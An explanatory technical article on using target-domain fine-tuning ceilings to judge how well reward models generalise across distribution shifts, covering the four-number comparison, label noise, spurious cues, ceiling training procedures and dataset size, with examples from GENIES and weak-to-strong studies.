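# Target-domain fine-tuning ceilings for judging how well reward models generalise

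## Why a transfer score needs a ceiling

A target-domain fine-tuning ceiling is an estimate of the best accuracy a reward model could reach on data unlike its training data. Researchers obtain it by training the same underlying language model directly on the new data and measuring its accuracy there. They need this estimate because a low score on new data has more than one possible cause, and they cannot identify the cause from the score alone.

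### Reward models and distribution shift

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, meant to be higher for better responses. It is mainly used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method for tuning language models such as chatbots. The language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) compares the reward model to the environment in ordinary reinforcement learning, except that developers have to learn the reward model from human preferences.

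Most reward models begin as language models. A developer takes a network that has already gone through pretraining on a large body of text (the base model), removes the final layer that predicts the next token (a word or a fragment of one), and puts in its place a small linear layer with one output. The training data consist of prompts with two responses each, one of which an annotator has marked as better. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, links scores to choices. If r(x, a) is the score of the better response a to prompt x, and r(x, b) the score of the worse response b, then

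P(a beats b) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

and training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability, averaged over the pairs. Only the difference between two scores matters, since adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. A single score therefore means little by itself, and studies of reward models mostly report pairwise accuracy: the share of held-out pairs in which the better response gets the higher score.

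A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model trains on (the source) and the data it is tested or used on (the target). *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) says that style, topic and implicit preference criteria may differ. The differences can be large even between datasets with the same stated purpose. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, compared two datasets of helpfulness preferences. In Anthropic Helpful, the average prompt is 162 tokens long and the average preferred response is 56. In HelpSteer3, the averages are 565 and 389. Annotation methods also differ. People labelled Anthropic Helpful by choosing between two responses, while the labels in UltraFeedback, a third helpfulness dataset, come from GPT-4's ratings.

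Developers cannot avoid such shifts, because they have labels for only some of the situations where a reward model will be used, and may never have reliable labels for others. This problem motivated Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*. They wanted to know whether a reward model tuned on instructions for which people can check the responses, such as a request for a healthy grocery list, would also judge responses that nobody can check well.

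### A score of 60% on Spanish instructions

Suppose a developer tunes a reward model on English pairs and then tests it on Spanish ones, where it picks the better response 60% of the time. The base model may represent Spanish well enough to tell a good answer from a bad one, but the tuning did not carry over because it tied the score to features that are of no use in Spanish. Or the base model may never have learned enough Spanish, because its pretraining text contained so little. Clymer and colleagues use this example to explain why they wanted a measure of capability alongside their transfer scores.

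Their base models may have seen too little Spanish. Most of them belonged to the LLaMA family, whose training data Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) describe in *LLaMA*. Two thirds of the mix came from a web crawl from which the developers had removed the non-English pages, and another 15% came from a second web corpus that had also gone through language identification. Spanish is named only as one of twenty languages in the Wikipedia portion, which made up 4.5% of the mix. The bigger LLaMA models trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so Wikipedia still supplied some 63 billion across the twenty languages. Someone has to measure whether the Spanish part of that is enough to judge answers in Spanish, because one can't work it out from the data mix.

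Other work on transferring reward models between languages states the same condition. In *Reuse Your Rewards*, Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) expected a model that judges quality in one language to do so in others if it understands them, and they relied on multilingual pretraining for that understanding. When such a model does badly in Spanish, its ability to judge quality may not have transferred, or it may not understand Spanish well enough.

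The developer would address poor transfer by changing the source data or the tuning method. If the base model lacks Spanish, the developer would need to change the base model, because work on the English tuning won't help much. Comparing the 60% with the model's English score also doesn't show which fault is present. A model that scores 85% in English and 60% in Spanish has lost 25 points, but either fault could produce that loss.

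### The inference from four numbers

The method adds a second model to the comparison. The developer takes the same base model, tunes it on Spanish pairs, and tests it on other Spanish pairs that it has not trained on. Four numbers then describe the situation, with letters that follow the usage of Clymer and colleagues:

- S, the transfer accuracy: accuracy on the target of the model tuned only on source data. Here it is 60%.
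- T, the ceiling: accuracy on the target of the same base model tuned on target data.
- Z, the zero-shot baseline: accuracy on the target with no tuning at all. Clymer and colleagues compute it by always picking the response to which the base model assigns the higher average log probability per token.
- Chance: the accuracy of guessing, which is 50% for pairs.

If T is 92%, the base model can rank Spanish responses very well after fine-tuning on Spanish preference data. The English-tuned model's score of 60% therefore cannot be due to a lack of Spanish. The 32-point gap between S and T is a failure of generalisation, caused by the source data or the tuning method.

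Now suppose T is 63%. Tuning on Spanish scored only three points higher than tuning on English, so there is little sign that much was lost by tuning on English instead. The ceiling could be low because the base model lacks knowledge of Spanish, or because the labels are noisy, since a model cannot reliably predict choices that are partly arbitrary. The ceiling model may also have trained badly, with a poor learning rate or too few examples, in which case a better run might have reached 80%.

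Label noise is a real concern with preference data. Wu and colleagues cite 67% agreement between human raters on Spanish summaries in Seahorse, a multilingual collection of rated summaries. If two raters err independently and equally often, 67% agreement means that each is right about 79% of the time, so a flawless judge would match a single rater's labels in only about 79% of cases. With labels of that quality, a ceiling in the seventies may be close to the best achievable score, and it is weak evidence about the limits of the base model.

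Z and chance fix the lower end of the scale. An S of 60% is ten points above chance. If Z is 59%, the English tuning added almost nothing on Spanish, because the untuned base model makes nearly as many correct choices. If Z is 45%, the tuning added 15 points. Z therefore affects how much of the accuracy can be attributed to the tuning, but not how to interpret the gap between S and T.

### What the inference assumes

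The argument works only if T is a fair estimate of what transfer could have achieved, and that rests on three assumptions.

The ceiling assumes that target training draws out knowledge the base model already has and adds none. If the Spanish pairs taught the model Spanish, a T of 92% would describe a model that knows more than the English-tuned one, and the 32-point gap would no longer be a failure of transfer. Clymer and colleagues defend this assumption by pointing out that fine-tuning data are a tiny part of everything a language model trains on, and they cite earlier work suggesting that fine-tuning does not teach new concepts or knowledge. They capped the target data at 650 examples to keep fine-tuning distinct from training proper, but they still list the teaching of new skills among the weaknesses of their measure. A few hundred pairs will hardly teach a model a language, but they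 could teach it to solve a simple puzzle. The cap is also far below the size of ordinary preference datasets, such as those in the study by Le and colleagues, which have between 7,862 and 115,396 training pairs.

The target labels have to measure what the developer means by "better". They can fail to do so because of noise or because of a spurious cue, a feature that happens to predict the label in one dataset. If a machine translator had written all the worse responses in the Spanish data and native speakers all the better ones, a ceiling model could score 92% by detecting translated prose, without judging the answers. Clymer and colleagues found a similar problem in their datasets on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), where particular prompts revealed the right answer, so they replaced some of their target datasets with cleaned versions.

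The ceiling model must also have trained well. In *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024) tuned reward models on about 86,000 English preference pairs and, separately, on Spanish machine translations of the same pairs. They then tested the models on a Spanish translation of RewardBench, a standard test set for reward models. With Llama-3.2-3B as the base, the English-tuned model scored 79.3% and the Spanish-tuned model 75.0%. With Qwen2.5-3B, the scores were 78.1% and 75.5%. The Spanish-tuned scores can't serve as ceilings, because the English-tuned models exceeded them. Flaws in the translated training data may account for part of the shortfall, which shows how hard it can be to tell a poor training run from poor training data.

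Each failure biases the verdict in a predictable direction. New knowledge and spurious cues raise the ceiling T, so the developer blames the tuning for a gap it did not cause. Noise and bad training lower T, so poor transfer looks like the best the base model allowed.

### Two studies that use ceilings

For reward models, this form of the ceiling goes back to Clymer and colleagues, who call it "target-tuned capability" and say they drew on earlier robustness benchmarks for their metrics. They assembled 69 source-target pairs in eight categories and tuned base models of four sizes, from OpenLLaMA-3B to LLaMA-30B, to judge which of two responses follows an instruction better. Six categories contain large shifts, such as from Python programming to US history, from easy mathematics to hard, or from general English instructions to ones with Spanish in the input or output. The other two contain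 diagnostic shifts, each built to expose one suspected failure. In one of these, the preferred response is always the shorter one in the source data and the longer one in the target data, so a model that has only learned to reward brevity will fail. For T, the study compared seven tuning methods on each target and kept the best result. Most response pairs set a clearly acceptable response against a clearly bad one, which should keep label noise low. ChatGPT wrote many of the responses, including most of the bad ones.

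Le and colleagues use the kind of preference data on which developers train to study weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a strong model learns from a weaker one's labels, as a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. A small teacher (Llama-3.2-1B or Qwen3-1.7B) trains on the original labels of one half of a dataset and then labels the other half. A student of about eight billion parameters from the same family trains only on the teacher's labels. Three of the six datasets cover helpfulness (Anthropic Helpful, HelpSteer3 and UltraFeedback) and three cover harmlessness (Anthropic Harmless, PKU-SafeRLHF and RAIL). Each student trains on one dataset and is tested on the other two in its group without further tuning, which makes 24 transfers over the two model families. S is the student's accuracy on the new dataset, and T is the accuracy the same strong model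 reaches on that dataset after training on the dataset's original labels.

The gap between S and T in this design combines the loss from changing datasets with the loss from the teacher's mistakes. To separate them, Le and colleagues also trained the strong model on the original labels of the source dataset and tested it on the target. Their full accuracy results list this source-trained model as the "strong ceiling", which is confusing because it is a ceiling only on the source dataset. On any other dataset it is a transfer model like the student, and the ceiling is the score of the strong model trained on that dataset.

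## Choosing and cleaning the target data

The obvious way to measure a ceiling is to train on one part of the target dataset and test on the rest. Clymer and colleagues first defined the ceiling more broadly, as the best accuracy any tuning method reaches on the target after training on source and target data together. No transfer score measured so far can exceed this ceiling, because a tuning method may ignore the target examples. The researchers then dropped the source data because mixing the two usually gave worse accuracy. This did not address spurious cues in the target data.

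### How a cue inflates the ceiling

The clearest case is their sycophancy data, where the telltale prompts correlate perfectly with the correct answers. Suppose every user in a dataset states a wrong answer before asking the question. The better response then always contradicts the user, so a model tuned on such pairs can score 100% by rewarding contradiction, even if it knows none of the answers.

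Suppose the base model has enough information to pick the right response in 70% of these pairs, and a source-tuned model picks it in 65%. The transfer is nearly complete, because the source-tuned model is only 5 points below what is achievable. If the developer uses the inflated ceiling of 100%, the gap appears to be 35 points, and they may spend weeks looking for a tuning method to close it when no method can do so fully.

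Models need very few examples to pick up something specific to a target. When Clymer and colleagues mixed target examples into a source set of 650, six examples from a sycophancy dataset were enough to raise accuracy on that dataset dramatically. Six examples can hardly teach a model many facts, so either the base model already knew the answers and the examples showed it which ones to prefer, or it found a cue specific to that dataset. Accuracy alone can't distinguish between these explanations. The preferred responses in the sycophancy data also often share the same words, which gives a model a second shortcut.

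Authorship is a less visible cue. Of the study's 68 datasets, 33 combine generated text with existing text, and in most of those ChatGPT wrote only the worse responses. A ceiling model could therefore gain accuracy by recognising ChatGPT's style. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that authorship does affect reward models, which had a slight but statistically significant preference for responses written by their own base models. Reward models trained on preference data from Tulu, a family of open language models, also favoured Tulu's responses more than reward models trained on another dataset did.

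Length can also be a cue. In the diagnostic shift from short to long preferred responses, a model tuned on the target data can reach 100% accuracy using word count alone.

### Target reference sets and their cost

For sycophancy, the study trained and tested the ceiling model on a target reference set, a version of the target data without the sycophancy prompts. With no user opinion in the prompt, the model can't succeed by choosing the answer that contradicts the user, so it has to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Removing prompts would not fix the length cue, because the responses would stay the same length. One option is to combine pairs in which the longer response is better with pairs in which the shorter one is better, so that length no longer predicts the label.

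The drawback is that S and T now come from different tests. The transfer model is still tested on the original target data, which includes user opinions, while the ceiling model is tested on the cleaned data. If the cleaned questions are easier, T is too high, and if cleaning removed useful context, T is too low. The original definition's guarantee also no longer holds, because a source-tuned model that tends to disagree with users could do better on the original data than its ceiling without having more knowledge.

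When Clymer and colleagues tuned LLaMA-30B on visual puzzles written as text, it scored 94.4% on one sycophancy dataset, against a ceiling of 96.8%. Part of that 2.4-point gap may arise because the two scores come from different tests. A developer can check this by also running the source-tuned model on the reference set, which requires no further training. The model's score there is directly comparable with T, and the difference between its two scores shows how much the sycophancy prompts affect it.

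Cleaning also works only on cues that somebody has noticed. Such cues are easy to spot in a diagnostic shift, where the researchers built the cue themselves, and much harder to spot in an ordinary dataset. For most of their distributions, Clymer and colleagues used the plain target as its own reference set, so those ceilings are only as good as the target's pairs and labels.

### How wrong labels limit any ceiling

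An undergraduate student audited samples from seven of the 68 datasets for the study. The student's choices agreed with the labels 93.8% of the time on average. The student disagreed with the label on one of the 141 pairs from six of the datasets combined, but agreed on only 14 of 23 pairs (61%) from the seventh, *change_my_view*.

The student also marked pairs as problematic if the instruction made no sense, the better response was ambiguous, or the text gave away the answer. Three of the 21 programming pairs were marked this way. In one, comments in the code showed where every bug was, which is another cue that a ceiling model could learn.

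*change_my_view* comes from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), which takes its labels from Reddit votes. As *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) explains, a comment counts as preferred over another if it was posted later but scored higher. The student was therefore guessing how Reddit users had voted. A model trained on a lot of forum text might guess better, so the ceiling could be higher than 61%. With only 23 pairs, the student's true agreement could also plausibly lie anywhere between about 40% and 80%.

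If a known share of labels is wrong, the limit follows from simple arithmetic. Let e be the share of wrong labels and a the share of pairs in which a model picks the truly better response. The model gets credit when it is right and the label is right, and also when both are wrong. If the two kinds of error are independent,

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = ½ + (a − ½)(1 − 2e).

A perfect judge has a = 1 and scores 1 − e. For everyone else, noise shrinks the distance from 50% by the factor 1 − 2e:

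| Wrong labels | Perfect judge | Judge right on 90% of pairs | Judge right on 70% of pairs | Gap between the 90% and 70% judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 90% | 70% | 20 points |
| 5% | 95% | 86% | 68% | 18 points |
| 10% | 90% | 82% | 66% | 16 points |
| 20% | 80% | 74% | 62% | 12 points |
| 30% | 70% | 66% | 58% | 8 points |
| 40% | 60% | 58% | 54% | 4 points |

Label noise lowers the ceiling and also hides failures of transfer. With 30% wrong labels, a real 20-point gap between the ceiling model and the source-tuned model appears as 8 points, which might be too small to detect with a small test set.

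Estimating e is the hard part. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran Cleanlab, a software library that flags examples whose labels conflict with a classifier's predictions, on five preference datasets. It flagged 1.4% of PKU-SafeRLHF, 6.1% of UltraFeedback, 39.0% of HH-RLHF (Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data) and 47.8% of SHP. If every flag were a random labelling error, no model could score above 61% on HH-RLHF, yet the models that Le and colleagues tuned on its two parts scored between 71% and 73%. Many of the flagged labels must therefore be correct, or wrong in ways that a model can predict. Pan and colleagues' method also assesses each response separately, so a decent response that lost to an even better one may look mislabelled. The flags are useful for choosing which pairs to recheck, but the share of pairs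 flagged should not be used as e.

Label errors also tend to cluster. Pan and colleagues argue that complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement. Models are likely to struggle with the same pairs, which breaks the independence assumption. The limit of 1 − e for a perfect judge still holds, but the other columns of the table become approximations.

Preference pairs often have no single right label. If 60% of annotators would prefer one response and 40% the other, the best prediction matches a randomly chosen annotator's label 60% of the time. The highest reachable accuracy on a dataset is therefore the average majority share across its pairs. If half the pairs split 95 to 5 and the other half 60 to 40, that is 77.5%. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) estimates each pair's split with existing reward models, and uses half of the dataset to correct their overconfidence. This takes little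 work, but the estimated limit then depends on how well those reward models predict preferences in the target domain, which is close to what the ceiling is meant to help judge.

Even a single annotator can be inconsistent. In the PRISM dataset, users rate responses in conversations from 1 to 100. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found 44 cases in PRISM where the same person rated the same response to the same prompt 15 to 90 points apart. The search only covered differences of at least 15 points, so these cases don't show how often annotators are inconsistent overall.

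Predictable errors instead raise the ceiling. Pan and colleagues mention AI judges that favour wordy but incorrect responses. Suppose such a judge mislabels 20% of pairs, always in favour of the longer response. A perfect judge of quality would match 80% of the labels, while a model tuned on them could learn to favour longer responses and score higher.

### The annotators' taste

Annotators may have consistent preferences that aren't necessarily errors, such as for short answers or for refusals with an explanation, and a model tuned on their labels will learn these too. Le and colleagues published simple diagnostics for their six datasets that show how much such conditions differ. Lengths in the table are average token counts.

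| Dataset | Prompt | Preferred response | Longer response preferred | Basis of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful | 162 | 56 | 59% | people choosing between two responses |
| HelpSteer3 | 565 | 389 | 56% | graded preferences from several people |
| UltraFeedback | 182 | 275 | 56% | GPT-4 ratings on several dimensions |
| Anthropic Harmless | 149 | 38 | 43% | people choosing between two responses |
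| PKU-SafeRLHF | 61 | 82 | 38% | which response is safer |
| RAIL | 137 | 47 | 34% | several responsible-AI criteria |

The preferred response is usually the longer one in the helpfulness data and the shorter one in the harmlessness data, perhaps because refusals are often brief. Le and colleagues only test transfer within each group, so a model that has learned a crude length rule can apply it to the new dataset and gain a few points.

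With the original labels on both datasets, the Llama model tuned on HelpSteer3 scored 61.0% on Anthropic Helpful and the Qwen model scored 58.4%, while always picking the longer response would score about 59%. The same base models reached 72.6% and 71.3% when tuned on Anthropic Helpful. These gaps of about 12 and 13 points look like a serious failure to generalise, and some of that failure may be real. HelpSteer3 has much longer prompts and responses, so a model tuned on it may have learned little about ranking two brief replies.

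But the ceiling models also learned from the target data what the Anthropic annotators liked, which the other models could not have learned from HelpSteer3. Le and colleagues acknowledge that prompts, response styles and labelling policies all change at once in their design, and that they can't separate the effects of each.

This effect could be large. Suppose the source and target annotators would agree on 85% of the target pairs, and both groups are perfectly consistent. A model that learned the source annotators' judgement without error would score 85% on the target, while a ceiling model could reach 100%. No tuning method could close that 15-point gap using source data alone, except by luck.

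*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to examine this taste directly. Its method describes the preferences a dataset can measure, which depend on how its responses differ, separately from the preferences its annotators express. The paper reports that a small number of readable features accounted for most of the preference signal across seven datasets. If so, a few hundred target pairs may be enough to teach a ceiling model much of the annotators' taste.

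The way annotators record their preferences matters too, even if their taste stays the same. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) compares PRISM's ratings with Community Alignment, a dataset in which users only mark the best of four responses. Ratings let a researcher pair any two responses with different scores, including near ties. With a best-of-four choice, the researcher can only pair the winner with a loser, because nobody ranked the losers. The same people and responses can therefore produce test sets of different difficulty, and so different ceilings, depending on the method.

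Whether the ceiling should include taste depends on what the developer wants to know. If the reward model will serve the target users, their taste is part of the task, and a gap caused by it is a reason to collect target labels. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) takes this view of disagreement in general. It compares building a preference dataset to running a survey, and advises choosing annotators who reflect the target population instead of trying to remove the differences between them.

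To test whether the ability to judge responses has transferred, a developer needs labels that follow one policy. The most direct approach is to have the source annotators label the target pairs and to compute both S and T on those labels. The clear-cut pairs that Clymer and colleagues used avoid much of the difficulty, because annotators with different tastes should mostly agree on them. Their response-quality datasets are an exception, because they include pairs in which both responses are bad and one is only less bad.

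### Checks to run before trusting a ceiling

The easiest check is to count how often the labels match a rule of always picking the longer response, and then a rule of always picking the shorter one. On RAIL, always picking the shorter response would match about 66% of the labels, so a ceiling of 70% there would be little evidence that the model can judge harm.

A stronger version trains a classifier on the responses without the prompts. The nearest published example for preference data is *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, an earlier version of the work by Movva and colleagues. The method converts each response into a numerical summary, breaks the summary into readable features with a network called a sparse autoencoder, and selects the features that predict the labels. In six widely used datasets, five to ten concepts, such as whether a response has several paragraphs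 with headers, accounted for much of the signal.

A high score from the responses alone doesn't prove that a cue exists, because a model can recognise gibberish without reading the question. A high score becomes a problem when it is close to T, because the ceiling model then gained little from the prompts. The check can also miss cues that depend on the prompt, such as a user's stated opinion. To find those, the developer can delete the question, keep the rest of the prompt and see whether a model still predicts the labels.

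*RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for reward models, takes four responses in different styles and has a language model write a separate prompt for each, asking for that style. Each response is therefore the right choice for one prompt and the wrong choice for the other three, so a reward model can't identify the right choice from the responses alone.

Developers can easily put duplicates in both the training and test data by accident. In a dataset like Community Alignment, each best-of-four choice yields three pairs with the same winning response. If a developer randomly assigns 80% of the pairs to training, each test pair has a 96% chance of sharing its winning response with at least one training pair. The ceiling model may then pick that response because it has memorised it. Splitting by prompt instead of by pair prevents this.

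Finding prompts that recur in slightly different wording requires a similarity search. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* used one on PRISM to test consistency. It first collected ratings of similar content by the same annotator, then narrowed them to identical prompts and responses. The same search would find repeats between a training set and a test set.

To measure label quality, someone has to relabel a sample without seeing the original labels. Clymer and colleagues relabelled 21 to 25 pairs per dataset, which is enough to reveal severe labelling problems. Perfect agreement on 25 pairs is still compatible with an error rate as high as about 11%, whereas perfect agreement on 300 pairs would lower that limit to 1%.

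The second opinion must also be independent. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) withheld one annotator's judgement on HelpSteer3 pairs and compared it with the judgements of the others. Agreement was 3.65 points higher on pairs where the others had strong preferences than on pairs where their preferences were weak. When the comparison reused the annotations behind the combined label, agreement was 100% at every preference strength because the label was being compared with itself.

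Finally, if target prompts follow a template, the training and test data should not share it. The ceiling model can be trained on some wordings and tested on others. *RMGAP* provides an example, with two paraphrases of every prompt that keep the requested preference but change the vocabulary and sentence structure. If the ceiling model's score drops sharply on new wordings, the original score partly reflected the template, and the score on the new wordings is the better estimate of T.

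## Training the ceiling model

Even with clean target data, the way a developer trains the model can make the ceiling, T, wrong. A badly chosen learning rate can lower accuracy by several points, which makes T too low. Reporting the best of many runs on the same test data makes T too high.

### The procedure in order

1. The developer takes the base model from which the source-tuned reward model started, in its original state. Continuing from the source-tuned model would mix source training into the ceiling.
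2. The ceiling model gets the same kind of reward head, with new random starting weights.
3. The developer divides the target pairs, by prompt, into a training set, a selection set and a test set.
4. The developer tunes the base model on the training set with several methods, trying several learning rates for each method that has one.
5. Each combination of method and learning rate runs with several random seeds, which change the starting weights of the head and the order of the examples.
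6. The combination with the highest average accuracy on the selection set becomes the ceiling model.
7. The developer tests the ceiling model once on the test set. Its average accuracy over the seeds is T.

If there are 2,000 labelled target pairs, 650 might go to training, 350 to selection and 1,000 to the test. The test set should be large because its size limits the precision of T. At a true accuracy of 90%, the standard error (the typical error due to which pairs happen to be in the test set) is 0.9 points with 1,000 pairs and 1.9 points with 250.

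Published splits also need checking for overlap. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) compared ways of tuning small models to detect unsafe prompts. They used the safety dataset Aegis 2.0, in which 219 of the 1,964 test prompts also appeared in the training split, 34 of them with a different label.

Several seeds are necessary because a single run can score low by chance. In simulations that Alderete and colleagues cite, comparing two methods with one run each missed three out of four real improvements. Le and colleagues averaged their ceilings over three seeds, whose scores had standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.8 points. More seeds reduce this noise but not the noise from a small test set, because every seed is tested on the same pairs.

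The source-tuned model should get an equally thorough search, or part of the gap between S and T will reflect unequal effort. Its selection set should consist of source pairs, because S must not depend on target labels. Results from Alderete and colleagues suggest that the search could matter a lot. At default learning rates, one of their two ways of tuning the same model trailed the other by 2.1 points on the dataset's own test split and by 5.8 points on WildJailbreak, a collection of synthetic adversarial prompts. Better learning rates removed the 2.1-point deficit. If they also shrink the 5.8-point deficit, skipping the search lowers S by more than it would lower T.

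### How GENIES trained its ceilings

Clymer and colleagues trained on at most 650 target pairs and compared seven tuning methods. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) worked best. It freezes each pretrained weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer uses W + cBA, where c is a fixed scaling factor. The number of columns in B, which equals the number of rows in A, is called the rank, and it limits how the layer can change. At rank 16, Alderete and colleagues trained 8.1 million adapter parameters in a model with 396 million parameters.

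The table gives each method's average accuracy on the targets of the study's 15 hardest shifts. The base model is LLaMA-30B, and the training data comes from the target itself.

| Method | What it changes or computes | Accuracy on the target |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | small additions to the weights | 94% |
| Mass Mean Shift | a direction in the model's activations | 86% |
| Contrastive Representation Arithmetic | a direction, from prompts ending in "yes" or "no" | 85% |
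| Linear Artificial Tomography | a direction, with either of two prompts | 84% or 80% |
| Prompt-tuning | trained vectors placed before the input | 84% |
| Few-shot | nothing; the prompt contains five examples | 61% |
| Contrast Consistent Search | a direction, found without labels | 53% |

LoRA gave the best accuracy on 81% of the study's targets. Mass Mean Shift, which compares average activations for good and bad responses, was best on 13%, and the other five methods were best on the remaining 6%. A developer with a limited budget could therefore run only LoRA and Mass Mean Shift and still include the best method for 94% of targets like these.

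Taking the best method makes sense if T is supposed to describe the base model, because a weak tuning method gives poor evidence of what the model can do. But the gap between S and T can then come partly from a weaker tuning method behind S. Suppose a prompt-tuned model scores 70% after source training and T is 94%. If prompt-tuning on the target itself reaches 84%, then 10 of the 24 points come from prompt-tuning being a weaker method and 14 from the change of data. The developer has already trained the prompt-tuned target model while looking for the best method, so reporting its score as well requires no extra training.

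The LoRA runs lasted 100 steps with 32 pairs per step, or almost five passes through 650 pairs. Clymer and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 25 steps and kept the one with the lowest evaluation loss. Most models converged within 50 steps and then began to overfit, fitting the training pairs more closely while getting worse on others. Keeping the last checkpoint could therefore have lowered the ceiling.

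Le and colleagues kept the last checkpoint, after three passes. They also tried early stopping on students trained on HelpSteer3 with a weaker model's labels. This raised the Llama student's accuracy on HelpSteer3 by 0.8 points and lowered the Qwen student's by the same amount. How the checkpoint is chosen may matter less with thousands of pairs than with 650, but two runs on imperfect labels are weak evidence.

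Clymer and colleagues ran all seven methods in GENIES on models with four-bit quantisation, which stores each weight in four bits to save memory. They estimate that this lowers accuracy by about 5%. The comparison between S and T remains fair because both models are quantised, but T probably underestimates what the model could do at full precision. Comparing a four-bit ceiling with a source-tuned model at full precision would make the transfer look better than it is.

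The researchers left source data out of the ceiling model's training set because mixing it with target data usually hurt performance. Their experiment with response length suggests a possible reason. In the shift from short to long preferred responses, LLaMA-30B still failed on the target when 65 of its 650 training pairs came from the target, even though its training loss fell almost to zero. The researchers suggest that the model may have memorised the 65 exceptions instead of unlearning the preference for short responses. A ceiling from that mixture would be much too low, since training on target data alone can bring a model to 100% accuracy.

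Mixing general preference pairs with target pairs can help a reward model keep its accuracy on ordinary responses while it learns from the target pairs. *HARVE* (2026), for example, tuned reward models on 157 pairs from the RewardHackBench benchmark and either 471 or 785 general pairs. If such a model were used as a ceiling, however, its score would depend on the ratio of general to target pairs.

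### How many target examples to use

If the model is trained on too few target pairs, it may not learn which parts of its existing knowledge the labels depend on, in which case T underestimates that knowledge. Training on too many pairs may teach the model new information, and T then overestimates what source training could have drawn out.

*Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025) shows how strongly the amount of data can affect accuracy. It trained reward models on four preference datasets, once with the full training split and once with a tenth of it.

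| Dataset | Full training split | One tenth | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 76.2% | 69.5% | 6.7 points |
| Argilla | 92.3% | 82.5% | 9.8 points |
| OpenRLHF Mixture | 85.6% | 77.9% | 7.7 points |
| HH-RLHF | 70.2% | 62.4% | 7.8 points |

Part of the difference is due to fewer weight updates rather than fewer examples. Both models made two passes through their data with the same batch size and learning rate, so the model with a tenth of the pairs also received a tenth as many updates. It might have done better with more passes or a higher learning rate. A developer who trains ceiling models on sets of different sizes should tune the number of passes for each size.

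A reward model trained on a tenth of HH-RLHF, roughly 16,000 pairs, reached only 62.4% accuracy, so a cap of 650 pairs would probably give a very low ceiling on such data. The cap worked in GENIES because most of its pairs were clear-cut, and a few hundred were enough for LoRA to average 94% even on the targets of the hardest shifts. In ordinary preference data, many labels are close calls or mistakes, and the model therefore needs more pairs to learn the pattern.

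The number of pairs also doesn't fully measure how much a model can learn from the target data. Alderete and colleagues trained a 400-million-parameter model with LoRA to output a verdict on each prompt, then trained it again to follow the verdict with a one-sentence reason. Adding the reasons raised accuracy by 4.0 points with the same number of prompts, while adding a meaningless sentence of equal length did not help. But a model about twenty times larger had written the reasons after seeing the correct labels, so some of the gain may reflect the larger model's knowledge. A score obtained this way would be a poor ceiling for a source-tuned model that learned from labels alone.

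The right number of pairs varies by target, so the developer should train on sets of several sizes and plot accuracy against size. If the curve flattens well before the largest size, the model had enough examples. If it is still rising at the largest size, more data would raise T further, but the developer can't tell from the curve whether the extra pairs are drawing out knowledge the model already had or adding new knowledge.

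Such a curve can come from a single training run. Alderete and colleagues saved checkpoints after 4,000, 8,000, 12,000 and 29,095 examples of a single pass, keeping the learning rate constant. If it had fallen during the run, the early checkpoints would have been unfinished versions of the final model rather than fair substitutes for models trained on less data.

### Matching the source and target sets

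The developer should train the source-tuned model and the ceiling model on the same number of pairs. If the ceiling model is trained on more, the gap between S and T reflects both the right domain and the bigger training set. GENIES largely avoids this problem, since its source sets also contained about 650 pairs.

The sets in Le and colleagues are much larger and far less equal. The halves on which the teacher and the student trained had the following sizes:

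| Dataset | Group | Pairs per half |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful | helpfulness | 57,698 |
| UltraFeedback | helpfulness | 26,874 |
| HelpSteer3 | helpfulness | 8,854 |
| Anthropic Harmless | harmlessness | 21,127 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | harmlessness | 13,437 |
| RAIL | harmlessness | 3,931 |

Le and colleagues do not specify whether they trained the strong models with original labels on the teacher's half of the data, the student's half or both. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, describe the usual recipe, in which the strong model trains on the student's examples with the true labels in place of the teacher's. Le and colleagues probably did the same. Because the two halves of each dataset are equal in size, Anthropic Helpful supplied 6.5 times as many pairs as HelpSteer3 whichever data they used.

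The Llama model tuned on HelpSteer3 scores 61.0% on Anthropic Helpful, 11.7 points below its ceiling of 72.6%. Some of that gap may be due to the ceiling model having 6.5 times as much data. Going by the HH-RLHF figures in *Alignment-Aware Decoding*, cutting the ceiling model's data to the size of HelpSteer3 could lower its score by several points.

Transfer in the other direction, from Anthropic Helpful to HelpSteer3, is a useful check because the source-tuned model then has more training data than the ceiling model. The source-tuned Llama model scored 67.8% on HelpSteer3 against a ceiling of 79.3%, a gap of 11.6 points, and the gap for Qwen was 13.9 points. A shortage of source data can't explain these gaps, so the difference between the datasets must account for much of the loss. The gaps for transfer to Anthropic Helpful remain harder to interpret.

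To measure how much of the gap comes from the larger amount of target data, the developer can train a second ceiling model on 8,854 pairs drawn at random from the Anthropic Helpful training data. If its accuracy were 68%, 7 of the 11.7 points would remain when the training sets are the same size, and the other 4.6 or so would be the benefit of more target data. The sample should be random because picking the cleanest pairs would change the quality of the data as well as the amount.

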